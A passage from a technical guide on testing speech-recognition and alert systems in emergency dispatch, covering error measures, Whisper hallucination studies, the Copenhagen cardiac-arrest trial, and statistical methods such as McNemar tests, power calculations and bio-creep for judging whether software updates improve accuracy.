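The WER also depends on the scoring rules. Many engineers remove fillers before they calculate it, which leaves 17 words. The wrong house number then gives a WER of 5.9%, and the transcript without fillers scores 0%. This is a fairer measure, but a wrong "please" would give the same 5.9% as the wrong house number.

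Number errors are common in real recordings. *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication* (Srivastava, Chou and colleagues, 2024) lists the most frequent confusions on Chicago police radio. Whisper often wrote "forty" when the speaker said "four", and "fifty" for "five". Some of these errors may come from the scoring. If an officer says "two four" and Whisper writes "24", converting the digits back into words gives "twenty four". A service therefore needs a rule for handling numbers before it starts counting errors.

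A wrong house number is also hard to spot, because the sentence still makes sense. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley examined recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who spoke Punjabi English. The recogniser's error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were substitutions. Of those substitutions, 32.4% changed the meaning but still made sense in context. Such errors affected about one word in 50. The recordings were research interviews, so the rate in a police interview could be quite different.

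### Sensitivity, specificity and the critical-error rate

An alert can fail by missing an emergency or by raising a false alarm, so it needs at least two measures. Suppose a service tests an alert on 200 recorded calls, 20 of them about a cardiac arrest:

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 17 | 9 |
| No alert | 3 | 171 |

Sensitivity is the share of real arrests that trigger an alert, here 17 out of 20, or 85%. Specificity is the share of other calls that trigger no alert, here 171 out of 180, or 95%. Dispatchers will also want to know the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that concern a real arrest, which is 17 out of 26, or 65%.

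The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common arrests are in the sample. If the same 20 arrests occurred among 2,000 calls, a specificity of 95% would produce 99 false alarms, and only 17 of the 116 alerts (15%) would be real. A supplier that tests its product on a set of calls with many arrests can therefore report correct figures that make false alarms look much rarer than they will be in service.

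The critical-error rate is the number of cases with a critical error divided by the number of cases in which one could have occurred. If callers give an address in 50 calls and the transcript gets three wrong, the rate is 6%. If call-takers correct two of the three before sending an ambulance, the rate for the service is 2%. For the cardiac-arrest alert, the three missed arrests give a rate of 15%. It's usually best to count calls rather than individual errors, because repeating the same wrong address three times in one call still puts only one patient at risk.

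### Why accurate alerts may not change what dispatchers do

The Copenhagen trial measured the software's accuracy and how well dispatchers performed with its help. The software processed 169,049 calls, including 1,110 about confirmed cardiac arrests that ambulance staff had not witnessed. Blomberg and colleagues compared its alerts with the dispatchers' own recognition of cardiac arrests, using the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to establish which patients had had one.

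| Measure | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

About 168,000 of the calls did not concern an arrest, so even a specificity of 97.4% meant roughly 4,400 false alarms, compared with about 940 correct alerts.

The researchers randomly assigned 5,242 calls that the software had flagged to two groups. Dispatchers saw the alert in one group, while in the other the software recorded the alert and its time without showing it. The researchers then removed the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

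Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they didn't. Chance could explain the difference (*P* = 0.15). A simple calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 percentage points worse with alerts to 6.8 points better. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest in both groups.

The 90.5% is higher than the dispatchers' overall sensitivity of 77.5%, probably because the comparison included only calls that the software had flagged, where the signs of an arrest may have been clearer. The trial therefore provides no data on arrests that the software missed.

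In the group with alerts, the software flagged all 318 arrests, but dispatchers did not recognise 22 of them. Blomberg and colleagues think dispatchers might have followed the alerts with more training. They also calculated that following every alert would have found 54 more arrests and increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. A service could reasonably accept that increase, but sensitivity does not measure it.

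The software's servers were also too small to handle every call, and about a quarter went unprocessed. The failures were random, so a sensitivity of 85.0% on processed calls corresponds to detecting about 64% of the arrests in all calls. A baseline should count an alert lost to a server failure as a missed alert.

### What three radio projects measured

Google reports that the WER at Watch Duty, a wildfire alert service, fell from 38% to 22.34% with a new transcription tool. It says the tool transcribes more than 200 hours of speech a day from about 400 radio feeds. In July 2026 the tool flagged the first dispatch to a night-time fire in Washington in under 30 seconds, and Watch Duty used the time to warn residents. This shows that the tool can work in a real emergency. But Google doesn't say how many fires the tool missed or how many false signals it sent to the volunteers, so readers can't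 calculate its sensitivity or positive predictive value.

Gartner, Vajpayee and colleagues at Purdue University tested whether dispatch radio could warn Indiana's traffic managers about incidents on 71 miles of a mostly rural motorway (*Utilizing Emergency Management Audio Messages for Traffic Incident Management Performance Measures*, 2026). They recorded more than 100,000 transmissions over seven weeks in 2025 and transcribed them with Whisper. A program then searched the text for a mention of the motorway together with a word such as "crash" or "fire". When it found both, it sent an email, on average 59 seconds after the transmission ended.

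The researchers also transcribed 2,907 recordings by hand and calculated the WER of each message. The table shows the averages for two of the recognisers they tested.

| Messages included | Whisper Turbo | Google Speech-to-Text |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.7% | 63.8% |
| More than 10 words | 39.9% | 45.8% |
| More than 20 words | 33.2% | 38.7% |

Google's recogniser looks better across all messages, and Whisper looks better on longer ones. This is partly because averaging the WERs of individual messages gives a one-word message the same weight as a long one. Suppose a recogniser adds three words to a one-word message, for a WER of 300%, and makes three errors in a 30-word message, for a WER of 10%. The average of the two WERs is 155%, but six errors in 31 words is a WER of 19%. A supplier should say which calculation it used.

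Leaving out short messages isn't safe. Many are acknowledgements such as "10-4", in which an error does little harm, but an error in a short message such as "not breathing" could do serious harm.

An earlier article by the same team, *Automatic Speech Recognition of Public Safety Radio Communications for Interstate Incident Detection* (2025), reports that the program picked out 87 transmissions. The program mapped 37 of them automatically, and the researchers mapped another 40 by hand. One transmission was about a lorry fire that caused a ten-mile queue but never appeared in the state's information system for drivers. Whisper transcribed that dispatch with a WER of 2%. Neither publication reports how many motorway incidents the keyword search missed among the other transmissions. Comparing the emails with the four counties' dispatch records could provide that number.

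Srivastava and colleagues focused on how accurate the transcripts were. They collected about 62,000 transmissions from Chicago police radio, 46 hours in all, with transcripts made by people. Whisper had a word error rate (WER) of 50.8%, compared with 27.3% for the best model, which the team had trained further on Chicago recordings. That model did almost as well in two parts of the city left out of its training, with WERs of 30% to 31%.

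Even this model's most common confusions included "six" for "two" and "eleven" for "seven". Chicago officers identify themselves by the number of the area they patrol, so one such error could attribute a message to the wrong officer. The study didn't report how often the model got a whole call sign or address right. ALCF's *Speech Recognition for Analysis of Police Radio Communication*, a summary from the Argonne National Laboratory computing centre where the team trained its models, mentions event detection and call classification as possible uses of the transcripts, but the study tested neither.

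### Words that nobody spoke

Recognisers sometimes produce fluent text that matches nothing in the recording, which researchers call hallucination. WER counts this text as inserted words if the recording contains some speech. WER is undefined for recordings without speech, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken, so a test that relies on it may leave those recordings out.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. In 2023 the researchers ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice. The recordings were of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. The researchers looked for passages that differed between the two runs and made the transcript longer than what the person had said, then checked them by hand.

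In one study, 1.4% of the transcriptions contained invented text, and 38% of those included something harmful, such as violence or a made-up name or illness. Invented text was more likely in recordings with long pauses, which put people with aphasia at a disadvantage. The true rate may have been higher, because the method would have missed any invented text that was the same in both transcriptions of a recording.

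More recent rates vary widely with the recordings. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) found invented text in about 0.014% of samples from standard English test sets, and in up to 1.8% of samples in which speakers switched between languages. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found that invented text was rare in parliamentary speech but reached 20% on noisier recordings. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that three recent recognisers other than Whisper wrote text for 25% to 29% of files containing only noise.

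The counting rule also changes the rate. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, played 42 clips of an empty room's background sound to a recent version of Whisper. It wrote words for 61.9% of them, but the rate rises to 100% if a lone full stop counts as output. For other sounds without speech, it wrote words for 89.9% of clips. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, reported 86.88% for the same version on a different collection. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier result of 40.3%.

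A supplier can reduce these rates by making the recogniser less likely to write anything, but it may also omit real speech. One modified version of Whisper in Zolkepli's tests wrote words for 16.7% of the empty-room clips, but it recovered only 41.1% of phrases that someone had spoken, compared with 69.8% for the unmodified model. A version trained on both silence and spoken examples of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent did better. It wrote words for 2.4% of the empty-room clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. A service should therefore measure invented text and omitted speech on the same version.

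An otherwise good transcript can contain invented text. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people compare the output of seven recognisers with recordings of companies' earnings calls. They chose recordings on which the recognisers disagreed, so the rates of invented text they found, from 21.4% to 43.8%, are much higher than a typical user would see. Some transcripts with invented text had a WER as low as 6.25%, and the researchers concluded that the WER can't reliably identify them. Many of the inventions were just "you", "okay" or "thank you". In an emergency call, an invented "okay" after "Is he breathing?" could be a critical error.

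### Choosing the calls

A random sample of recent calls shows how the system performs overall, but it may include very few callers from the groups for whom the system works worst. The service can divide its calls into groups and sample each one separately. Srivastava and colleagues did this for 11 parts of Chicago, by day and by night, for a total of 22 groups.

If the sample contains extra calls from small groups, the overall average has to allow for that. Suppose 90% of callers speak the main language and have a critical-error rate of 2%, while the other 10% have a rate of 12%. A sample of 200 calls from each group would give a simple average of 7%. Weighting each group by its share of real calls gives the correct overall rate:

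$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 12\% = 3\%$$

The service should publish the 12% alongside the 3%. Most services will want to sample at least the following differences.

- **Accent.** English Language Toolkit, a University of York website, describes research on police interviews in which recognisers made more errors, and more problematic ones, for speakers with non-standard accents. People who know the local accents should label the calls, and they should be free to answer "unknown".
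- **Language.** Good results in one language don't carry over to others. In Zolkepli's tests, a version of Whisper that developers had retrained for Malay had a WER of 3.5% on clear English, the same as OpenAI's own large-v3 version. In the typical language of the 58 he tested, the retrained version made more character errors than there were characters in the correct text.
- **Distress.** Listeners can mark whether a caller is calm, crying, shouting, whispering or short of breath. They should do so before they see the transcript, because a bad transcript might make a call seem more chaotic than it was.
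- **Noise and silence.** The sample should include sirens, traffic, bad lines and calls in which hardly anyone speaks. In *Robocalls* (2026), a study of unwanted phone calls, the most common word in transcripts of recordings with little speech was "thank", which Whisper had probably invented. An emergency service gets nearly silent calls from people who are hiding or about to lose consciousness.
- **Site.** Whisper's typical confidence was 46% at one of the Purdue team's receiving sites and over 51% at the other two. Gartner and colleagues warn that a threshold suited to one site could discard valid messages at another.

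These groups overlap, and few services will have enough whispered calls in every language to report results for each combination. They can still examine each critical error in the small groups. The number of calls needed to compare two versions is a separate calculation.

### Agreeing on what the caller said

All of these measures need a reference transcript, a record of what people actually said. Existing documents are often unsuitable. Police interview records in England and Wales, for example, are usually written by untrained transcribers and contain summaries and paraphrases, according to *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews* (2023). A system could transcribe every word correctly and still seem to make many errors when compared with such a record.

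Careful transcribers disagree as well. When Srivastava and colleagues compared different people's transcripts of the same Chicago police radio, the median WER was 25.9% for professionals and 28.9% for the others. About 13% of the transmissions contained something a transcriber couldn't understand. The best model's 27.3% is in the same range, but the comparison isn't exact because the people heard long recordings and the model got one transmission at a time. A similar WER also doesn't make the model as safe as a person. Someone who can't make out a number can mark it as unintelligible, while Whisper has no such mark and may write a plausible number instead.

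A service can make its reference transcripts in these steps:

1. Two people transcribe each call independently from the audio. They don't start from the system's output, because it could influence what they think they hear.
2. Both follow the same written rules for numbers, fillers and overlapping speech, and both have a list of local street names. In Chicago, transcribers put words in brackets if they were 50% to 90% sure of them, and marked anything less certain as unintelligible.
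3. A third person listens wherever the two disagree and decides. Barański and colleagues used this arrangement to label invented text, and also had the third person correct the transcripts supplied with the recordings, which were often wrong.
4. Someone with the right expertise marks the addresses, doses, call signs and symptoms, so that the service can score them separately.
5. The service reports how often the first two people disagreed on those critical items. If they disagree on 5% of addresses, a difference of one percentage point between two systems may reflect the transcribers' choices.

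Unclear passages should stay in the test. If nobody can make out a house number and the system displays one without a warning, the service should count that separately as an unsupported output.

Outside records can settle some disputes. The place where the crew found the patient can confirm an address, and a hospital diagnosis can confirm a cardiac arrest. These records have limits, because the system may have correctly transcribed a wrong address that the caller gave. That would still count as a harmful event for the service, but not as a recogniser error.

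### Recording the baseline before staff see the output

A service buying its first system should measure its own performance before staff see any of the system's output. Alerts shown on only some calls can change how staff handle the rest. Blomberg and colleagues acknowledge that dispatchers in their trial may have learned from the alerts and then done better on calls without them. If so, the trial underestimated the software's benefit.

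The Copenhagen method of recording hidden alerts is still useful for a baseline. For a few weeks, the new system can process live calls while its output goes only to a log. The service then has results from both the system and the unaided staff for the same calls. The period should include nights, weekends and busy days, and the service should note anything unusual that could affect a later comparison, such as a flu outbreak or a storm.

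For each call in the sample, the service should keep:

- the audio and the agreed reference transcript, for as long as the law allows;
- the system's first output, its final output and the time of each;
- what the staff member entered, any later correction, and when the ambulance left;
- the version of every part of the system, with its thresholds and settings;
- the outcome, such as the address where the crew arrived or the hospital diagnosis;
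- any period when the system was down.

The service should write down which errors count as critical before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, someone who learns that the system gets many apartment numbers wrong may then decide that those errors aren't critical.

If staff already use the system, as in Seattle, the service can no longer measure how they would perform if they had never seen it. Recordings from before the launch can help, but staff and procedures may have changed. The service could also hide the output on a random share of calls, once clinicians have judged this safe. In either case, it can measure the current version as a baseline for the next update. It should withhold some of those calls from the supplier for that comparison.

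## Testing whether an update is an improvement

Once a service has a baseline, it can test an update by running the old and new versions on the same calls and counting separately the calls that the update repaired and those it broke. The test has five steps:

1. Freeze both versions. Record the model, vocabulary, thresholds, instructions and outside components of each, and let nobody change them until the test is over. If you can't freeze an outside company's translation service, run both versions on the same day.
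2. Run both versions on the same calls. Neither version should have trained on these calls, and the supplier shouldn't have seen them.
3. Compare the results call by call, and count the repairs and regressions for each kind of critical error.
4. Have someone listen to every call with a critical regression.
5. Apply an acceptance rule that the service wrote down before the test began.

The rule for accepting an update has to be set before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen them can nearly always find a measure on which the update did well. An emergency centre's rule for addresses might require the update to correct more errors than chance would explain, and might list a few new errors that would block it however many old ones it corrected.

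Some recognisers give different results each time they process the same call. Running the old version twice on the same calls shows how much the results vary without an update. If 12 calls get different results between those two runs and the update changes the results of 65, the update has probably had an effect, but some of those 65 would have changed anyway.

### Forty repairs and 25 regressions

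Suppose a centre tests an update on 2,000 calls in which the caller gave an address.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,875 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 |

The old version got 1,900 addresses right and the new one got 1,915. The net gain is 15 calls, or 0.75 percentage points.

To find out whether chance could explain the gain, the centre can use McNemar's test, named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar. It uses only the 65 calls on which one version was right and the other wrong, because the other 1,935 don't favour either version. If the versions were equally good, each of the 65 calls would be as likely to be a repair as a regression, like the toss of a coin. With *b* repairs and *c* regressions, the test statistic is

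$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|40-25|-1)^2}{40+25} = \frac{196}{65} \approx 3.02$$

The denominator is the variance that *b* − *c* would have if the coin were fair. Subtracting 1 is a continuity correction, which compensates for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve.

A value of 3.02 gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. If the versions were equally good, about 8% of such tests would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. This isn't the same as an 8% chance that the update is useless. The usual limit is 5%, which corresponds to a statistic of 3.84, so the test hasn't established a gain by that standard.

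An improvement hasn't been ruled out either, since the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 percentage points worse to 1.54 points better. If one of the 25 regressions had been a repair instead, *p* would have been 0.047, just below the 0.05 threshold.

Using the same calls for both versions makes the test more sensitive. If the centre had tested each version on a different set of 2,000 calls and got the same totals, *p* would have been about 0.26, because one set might have been harder.

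Running both versions on the same calls also saves much of the listening. If both write the same address, either both are right or both are wrong, so the call can't be a repair or a regression. A program can pick out the calls on which the addresses differ, and people need to check only those, without being told which version wrote which address. A centre could compare two versions on 50,000 recorded calls this way. It would still need its baseline sample, because this method misses every error the versions share.

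### Why someone has to listen to the 25

The *p*-value depends only on the numbers of repairs and regressions, not on how serious they are. It would still be 0.08 if most of the 40 repairs corrected the spelling of streets that crews would have found anyway, while four of the 25 regressions would send an ambulance to the wrong town. If the update had repaired 80 calls instead of 40, *p* would have been far below 0.001, even though those four errors would remain.

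For each regression, the reviewer should work out what caused it, whether staff would have caught it, and whether it is likely to happen again. Several regressions may share a cause, such as a noise filter that removes quiet consonants, so the supplier may be able to fix them together.

Suppose six of the 25 come from a harbour district that makes 3% of the calls. For any one district, chance would produce a cluster that large less than once in 10,000 tests. But a reviewer who looks through dozens of districts, accents and types of phone line will find some clusters that arise by chance. The centre should therefore test more calls from the harbour district before it releases the update there.

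A critical regression should not always block an update. Rejecting this update would leave the 40 repaired addresses wrong, which also puts callers at risk. A rule against all regressions would be hard to defend, since almost any retrained model will get a few calls wrong that its predecessor got right. The centre has to decide beforehand which errors it won't accept in exchange for repairs elsewhere, and dropping the "not" from "not breathing" is an obvious candidate.

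### How many calls a rare error needs

Suppose the current version gets 1% of addresses wrong and the supplier says the update halves that. The centre wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power, and will use a two-sided test at the 5% level. If each version gets its own calls, the number needed per version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.014875}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}700$$

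Here $p_1$ is 0.01 and $p_2$ is 0.005. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The denominator is the square of the difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$, so the number of calls needed grows quickly as the improvement gets smaller.

The calculation assumes that the calls are independent, that they resemble the calls the centre will receive later, and that the reference transcripts are right. Even if these assumptions hold, the test will miss a real halving one time in five.

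When both versions are tested on the same calls, the number depends on how many calls the update changes. The table gives approximate totals for the same fall from 1% to 0.5%.

| Design | What the update does | Calls needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls for each version | Halves the error rate | 9,400 |
| Same calls for both | Makes errors unrelated to the old version's | 4,700 |
| Same calls for both | Repairs 0.8% of calls and breaks 0.3% | 3,450 |
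| Same calls for both | Repairs 0.5% of calls and breaks none | 1,600 |

A centre won't know in advance which row applies, so it can first run both versions on a few hundred calls to see how often the outputs differ, and then plan for the less favourable case.

Only calls in which the error could have occurred count towards the sample size. Detecting a fall in missed cardiac arrests from 15% to 10% takes about 680 confirmed arrests per version if each version is tested on different calls. At the rate in the Copenhagen trial, 680 arrests would take about 104,000 calls. A centre can shorten the wait by using recordings of past arrests, but it would also need a sample of ordinary calls to check for false alarms.

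### Twelve tests a year

A supplier that releases an update every month gives the service twelve chances a year to be wrong. If all twelve updates are useless and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{12} \approx 0.46$$

With a two-sided 5% test, an update with no effect looks significantly better only 2.5% of the time, because the other half of the false alarms point to a decline. Even so, the chance of at least one false pass in a year is 26%, which is high.

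The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With twelve tests a year, each uses a significance level of about 0.42% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false pass in the year below 5%, but testing for a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 8,200 calls per version instead of 4,700.

The same problem arises within a single test if someone checks the result every few hundred calls and stops as soon as *p* drops below 0.05. With five equally spaced checks, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%. To check early, a service should fix the number of checks beforehand and use a group sequential test, which divides the 5% among them.

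### How small losses add up

Some updates don't need to improve accuracy. A supplier may have to fix a security fault or replace a component that is no longer available, and the service then only has to check that the new version isn't appreciably worse. In a non-inferiority test, the service sets a margin, such as 0.5 percentage points, and accepts the update if the confidence interval excludes a larger loss. The update with 40 repairs and 25 regressions would pass, because its interval includes losses of at most 0.04 points.

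If a rule allows small losses and compares each update only with the version before it, ten updates that are each 0.5 points worse can all pass while accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. A series of drugs can decline in the same way when each has to be only about as good as the last, which researchers who study drug trials call bio-creep.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates bio-creep in diagnostic software. A new version is acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity are each no more than five points below those of the comparison version, and at least one is higher. The paper tests several approval rules on simulated developers.

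One developer's versions got worse over 200 rounds. Each version was 2.5 points worse than the previous one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated each round. Every step was acceptable on its own, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Another developer's versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the average sensitivity of the approved version at the end.

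| Approval rule | Versions that gradually get worse | Versions that improve, then go up and down |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the last approved version let the first developer's software lose more than seven points of sensitivity and about as much specificity. Comparing only with the first version prevented most of that loss but did badly with the second developer. Once the software had improved, a version much worse than the improved one could still beat the original, and this rule approved about 42 updates.

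The last rule did well in both cases. It compares each candidate with every version approved so far, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison the candidate fails. It also has a budget for wrong approvals. Each new candidate uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again after a fixed number of rounds.

This protection delays good updates. In another simulation, the developer retrained a model on a growing set of data, and nearly every version was better than the last. All the rules that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of about 95%, but the average over the whole period was 82.5% under the strict rule and 92.2% when every update was approved. If a supplier's updates are usually good, a strict rule leaves patients or callers with the weaker version for longer.

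The strict rule also failed when conditions changed so much that the better version in one period became the worse one in the next. Average sensitivity was then 68.7%, compared with 71.2% without any updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that changing conditions also undermine the earlier protections, which limit wrong approvals only if the data distribution stays the same. A new phone network or a change in who calls an emergency centre could alter that distribution.

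These were simulations of simple classifiers, with fresh test data in every round, so the percentages don't predict how far a speech system would decline. But the simulations do show why a centre should keep its earlier approved versions working, so that it can compare each candidate with them. Feng and colleagues also suggest that human experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

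### Using the same test calls again

Fresh test calls are expensive because people have to transcribe them, so a service may want to use the same 2,000 for every update. The supplier may then gradually learn what those calls contain, even without cheating. If a change to the noise filter passes and a change to the vocabulary fails, the supplier will make more changes to the noise filter, and some of them will help only with those 2,000 calls.

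Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated an extreme case in which the initial model was the best possible, so every change made it worse. A developer proposed 50 changes, and a test on the same 100 cases approved or rejected each one at the 10% level. The developer learned only whether each change had passed and, when one did, pushed the same part of the model further in the same direction.

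This procedure approved at least one harmful change in 75% of the simulations. On average, the tests indicated that the model's area under the curve had risen by at least 0.02, when it had in fact fallen by 0.025. The area under the curve is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

As a first step in their remedy, the researchers tell the developer only whether each update is "approved" or "not approved". Even this reveals some information, and the developer's next proposal can depend on it. With 15 updates, there are 32,767 possible combinations of an update and the answers before it. A Bonferroni correction for all of them makes each test extremely strict.

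Feng and colleagues relaxed this in two ways. When an update passes, its share of the permitted error carries over to later tests. Their methods also account for the similarity between successive versions, which tend to get the same cases right or wrong. One method requires the developer to write down a retraining plan in advance, and it becomes more sensitive the more closely the real updates follow that plan.

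In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 possible updates, most of them beneficial, the standard Bonferroni correction approved an average of two updates, while the method with the retraining plan approved 5.5. In the simulation with harmful changes, all the corrected methods kept the chance of a wrong approval to the intended 10%.

A supplier can't fix 25 wrong addresses without learning something about them, but once it has heard the calls, they are no longer unseen. One solution is for the service to keep two collections of calls. It uses the first to decide on updates and tells the supplier only the decision. When the supplier needs to hear a failed call, the service moves that call to the second collection, which every later version must also pass, and replaces it with a new one. The second collection shows whether old faults have come back, but it can't provide an error rate because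 it contains only calls that some version got wrong.

### What the old version's record is worth

A supplier may argue that a new version needs little testing because the old one worked well for years. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how much support such a record can give. It considers how likely a new system is to fail on a randomly chosen demand, such as a call, if it does the same job in the same conditions as the system it replaces.

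The old record says nothing about the new version unless something connects the two. In their analysis, the connection is the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, written as

$$P(\text{failure rate}_{\text{new}} \le \text{failure rate}_{\text{old}}) = c$$

The researchers used conservative Bayesian inference. They calculated the worst expected failure rate consistent with the few beliefs that the assessor could justify, instead of asking the assessor for a complete set of beliefs about both systems.

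Suppose the old version is known to fail on one call in 1,000, and the assessor is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any testing, the worst-case expected failure rate of the new version is

$$1-0.9\times(1-0.001) \approx 10.1\%$$

The figure is so high because of the remaining 10% of doubt. The assumptions don't limit how much worse the new version could be, so the calculation has to allow for one that fails on every call.

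Testing soon removes that extreme possibility. Suppose the assessor is only 99% sure that the old version fails on at most 0.1% of calls, and still 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The worst-case figure starts at 11.1% and drops to 0.104% after 1,000 calls without a failure. It never falls below 0.1%, however many more calls the new version handles correctly, because the assessor's stated beliefs leave open that the old version's failure rate is 0.1% and that the new one is no better.

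To get below that limit, the assessor needs grounds for believing that the old version might have been much better than 0.1%. For example, if the assessor gives it a 50% chance of having no faults at all, the worst-case figure falls to about 0.004% after 10,000 calls without a failure. That belief may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but it isn't for a speech recogniser, because speech recognisers make mistakes.

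Littlewood and colleagues prove that when an assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, using the old version's record as the starting estimate for the new one and revising it as test results come in is too optimistic. This is surprising because the method seems cautious. The table uses one of their examples, in which the old record suggests about one failure in 1,000 calls but leaves some uncertainty. The middle column shows the results of ordinary Bayesian updating, and the last column gives their worst case.

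| Test calls without a failure | Expected failures per million calls, starting from the old record | Worst case if the new version is certainly no worse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 999 |
| 1,000 | 473 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 83 | 138 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 26 |

An improvement can make a fault harder to find. Suppose the old version might have failed once in 100 calls. If the new version fails as often, it will almost certainly fail during a test of 10,000 calls, so a test without failures would rule out that rate. But if the new version is better and fails only once in 10,000 calls, it has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. A test without failures is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the new version were known to fail exactly as often as the old one.

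The old version's record can still save some testing. A standard calculation, which ignores that record, requires about 175,000 calls without a failure to support a failure rate of 26 per million with 99% confidence. If it is certain that the new version is no worse than the old, the conservative method reaches an expected rate of 26 per million after 100,000 calls. If confidence that it is no worse is only 90%, the conservative method needs 100,000 calls to support a rate of 114 per million, while the standard calculation needs only about 40,000. Littlewood and colleagues chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily, so they shouldn't serve as targets.

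The judgement depends on whether it is justified to assume that the update is no worse than the version it replaces. This may be a fair assumption if an engineer has corrected one known fault and changed nothing else, though even a repair can introduce a new fault. A better component can also make the whole system worse if its specification doesn't match what the system needs. The assumption is harder to defend when a speech model is retrained, because retraining can change the model's behaviour on every call and cause forgetting.

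The argument also assumes that the conditions stay the same. The Ariane 5 rocket reused an inertial platform from Ariane 4 in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. Littlewood and colleagues point out that their mathematics applies equally to old software in a new environment. A dispatch system with a good record in one city therefore needs testing before another city relies on it, even if the software is identical.

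Their calculations cover only tests with no failures. A recogniser that gets 1% of addresses wrong will fail about 20 times in 2,000 calls, so a centre can't use these results for ordinary transcription errors. The results are useful for rarer failures, such as an alert that never reaches the dispatcher's screen. For addresses and doses, a paired test of the new version gives much more direct evidence than the old version's history.

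Recent work extends the method to self-driving vehicles, whose software and surroundings both change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines evidence from before a change with weighted evidence from after it, which reduces how much new evidence is needed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a related approach by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping. The operator begins with limited use, and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about the next. A speech supplier that relied on either approach would still have to state and justify the assumptions that link old evidence to the new version.

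### When testing can't reach the target

No realistic amount of testing is enough for the most demanding safety targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers aircraft control software with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail on average once in ten billion hours, which is more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

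Butler and Finelli also examined whether a record of repairs could reduce the testing time needed. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they remove each fault, and extend the line to predict the rate after the latest repair. In one of the six programs in the study, the chance of failure on a single input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the line and calculated that the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. Even if the line stayed straight that far beyond the data, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

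Speech systems are easier to test than flight controls. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly and that engineers can test much faster than real time. An emergency centre may get a call every few minutes, but a computer can process thousands of recordings overnight. The reliability targets are also less extreme, since dispatchers and clinicians make errors too.

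But someone still has to check whether each output was right, and that takes much longer than processing the recording. By the rule of three, showing that critical errors occur in fewer than one in 100,000 calls requires about 300,000 calls without such an error. If a person needs ten minutes to check each call, that is 50,000 hours, or about 30 years for one full-time employee. Checking only the calls where two versions differ would take far less time, but it can't show how often both are wrong.

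Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". A service that needs a lower rate of harm than its tests can demonstrate has to get the rest of its protection from outside the software. For example, when a caller gives an address, the call-taker could write down what she hears and read it back to the caller before she looks at the screen.

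## Releasing, monitoring and withdrawing updates

A speech model that is never updated can become less accurate as the town builds new streets, hospitals adopt new drugs, people with other accents move in and the phone company replaces its equipment. Refusing all updates is therefore also risky, even though tests can't rule out every rare error in a new version.

### What a locked model costs

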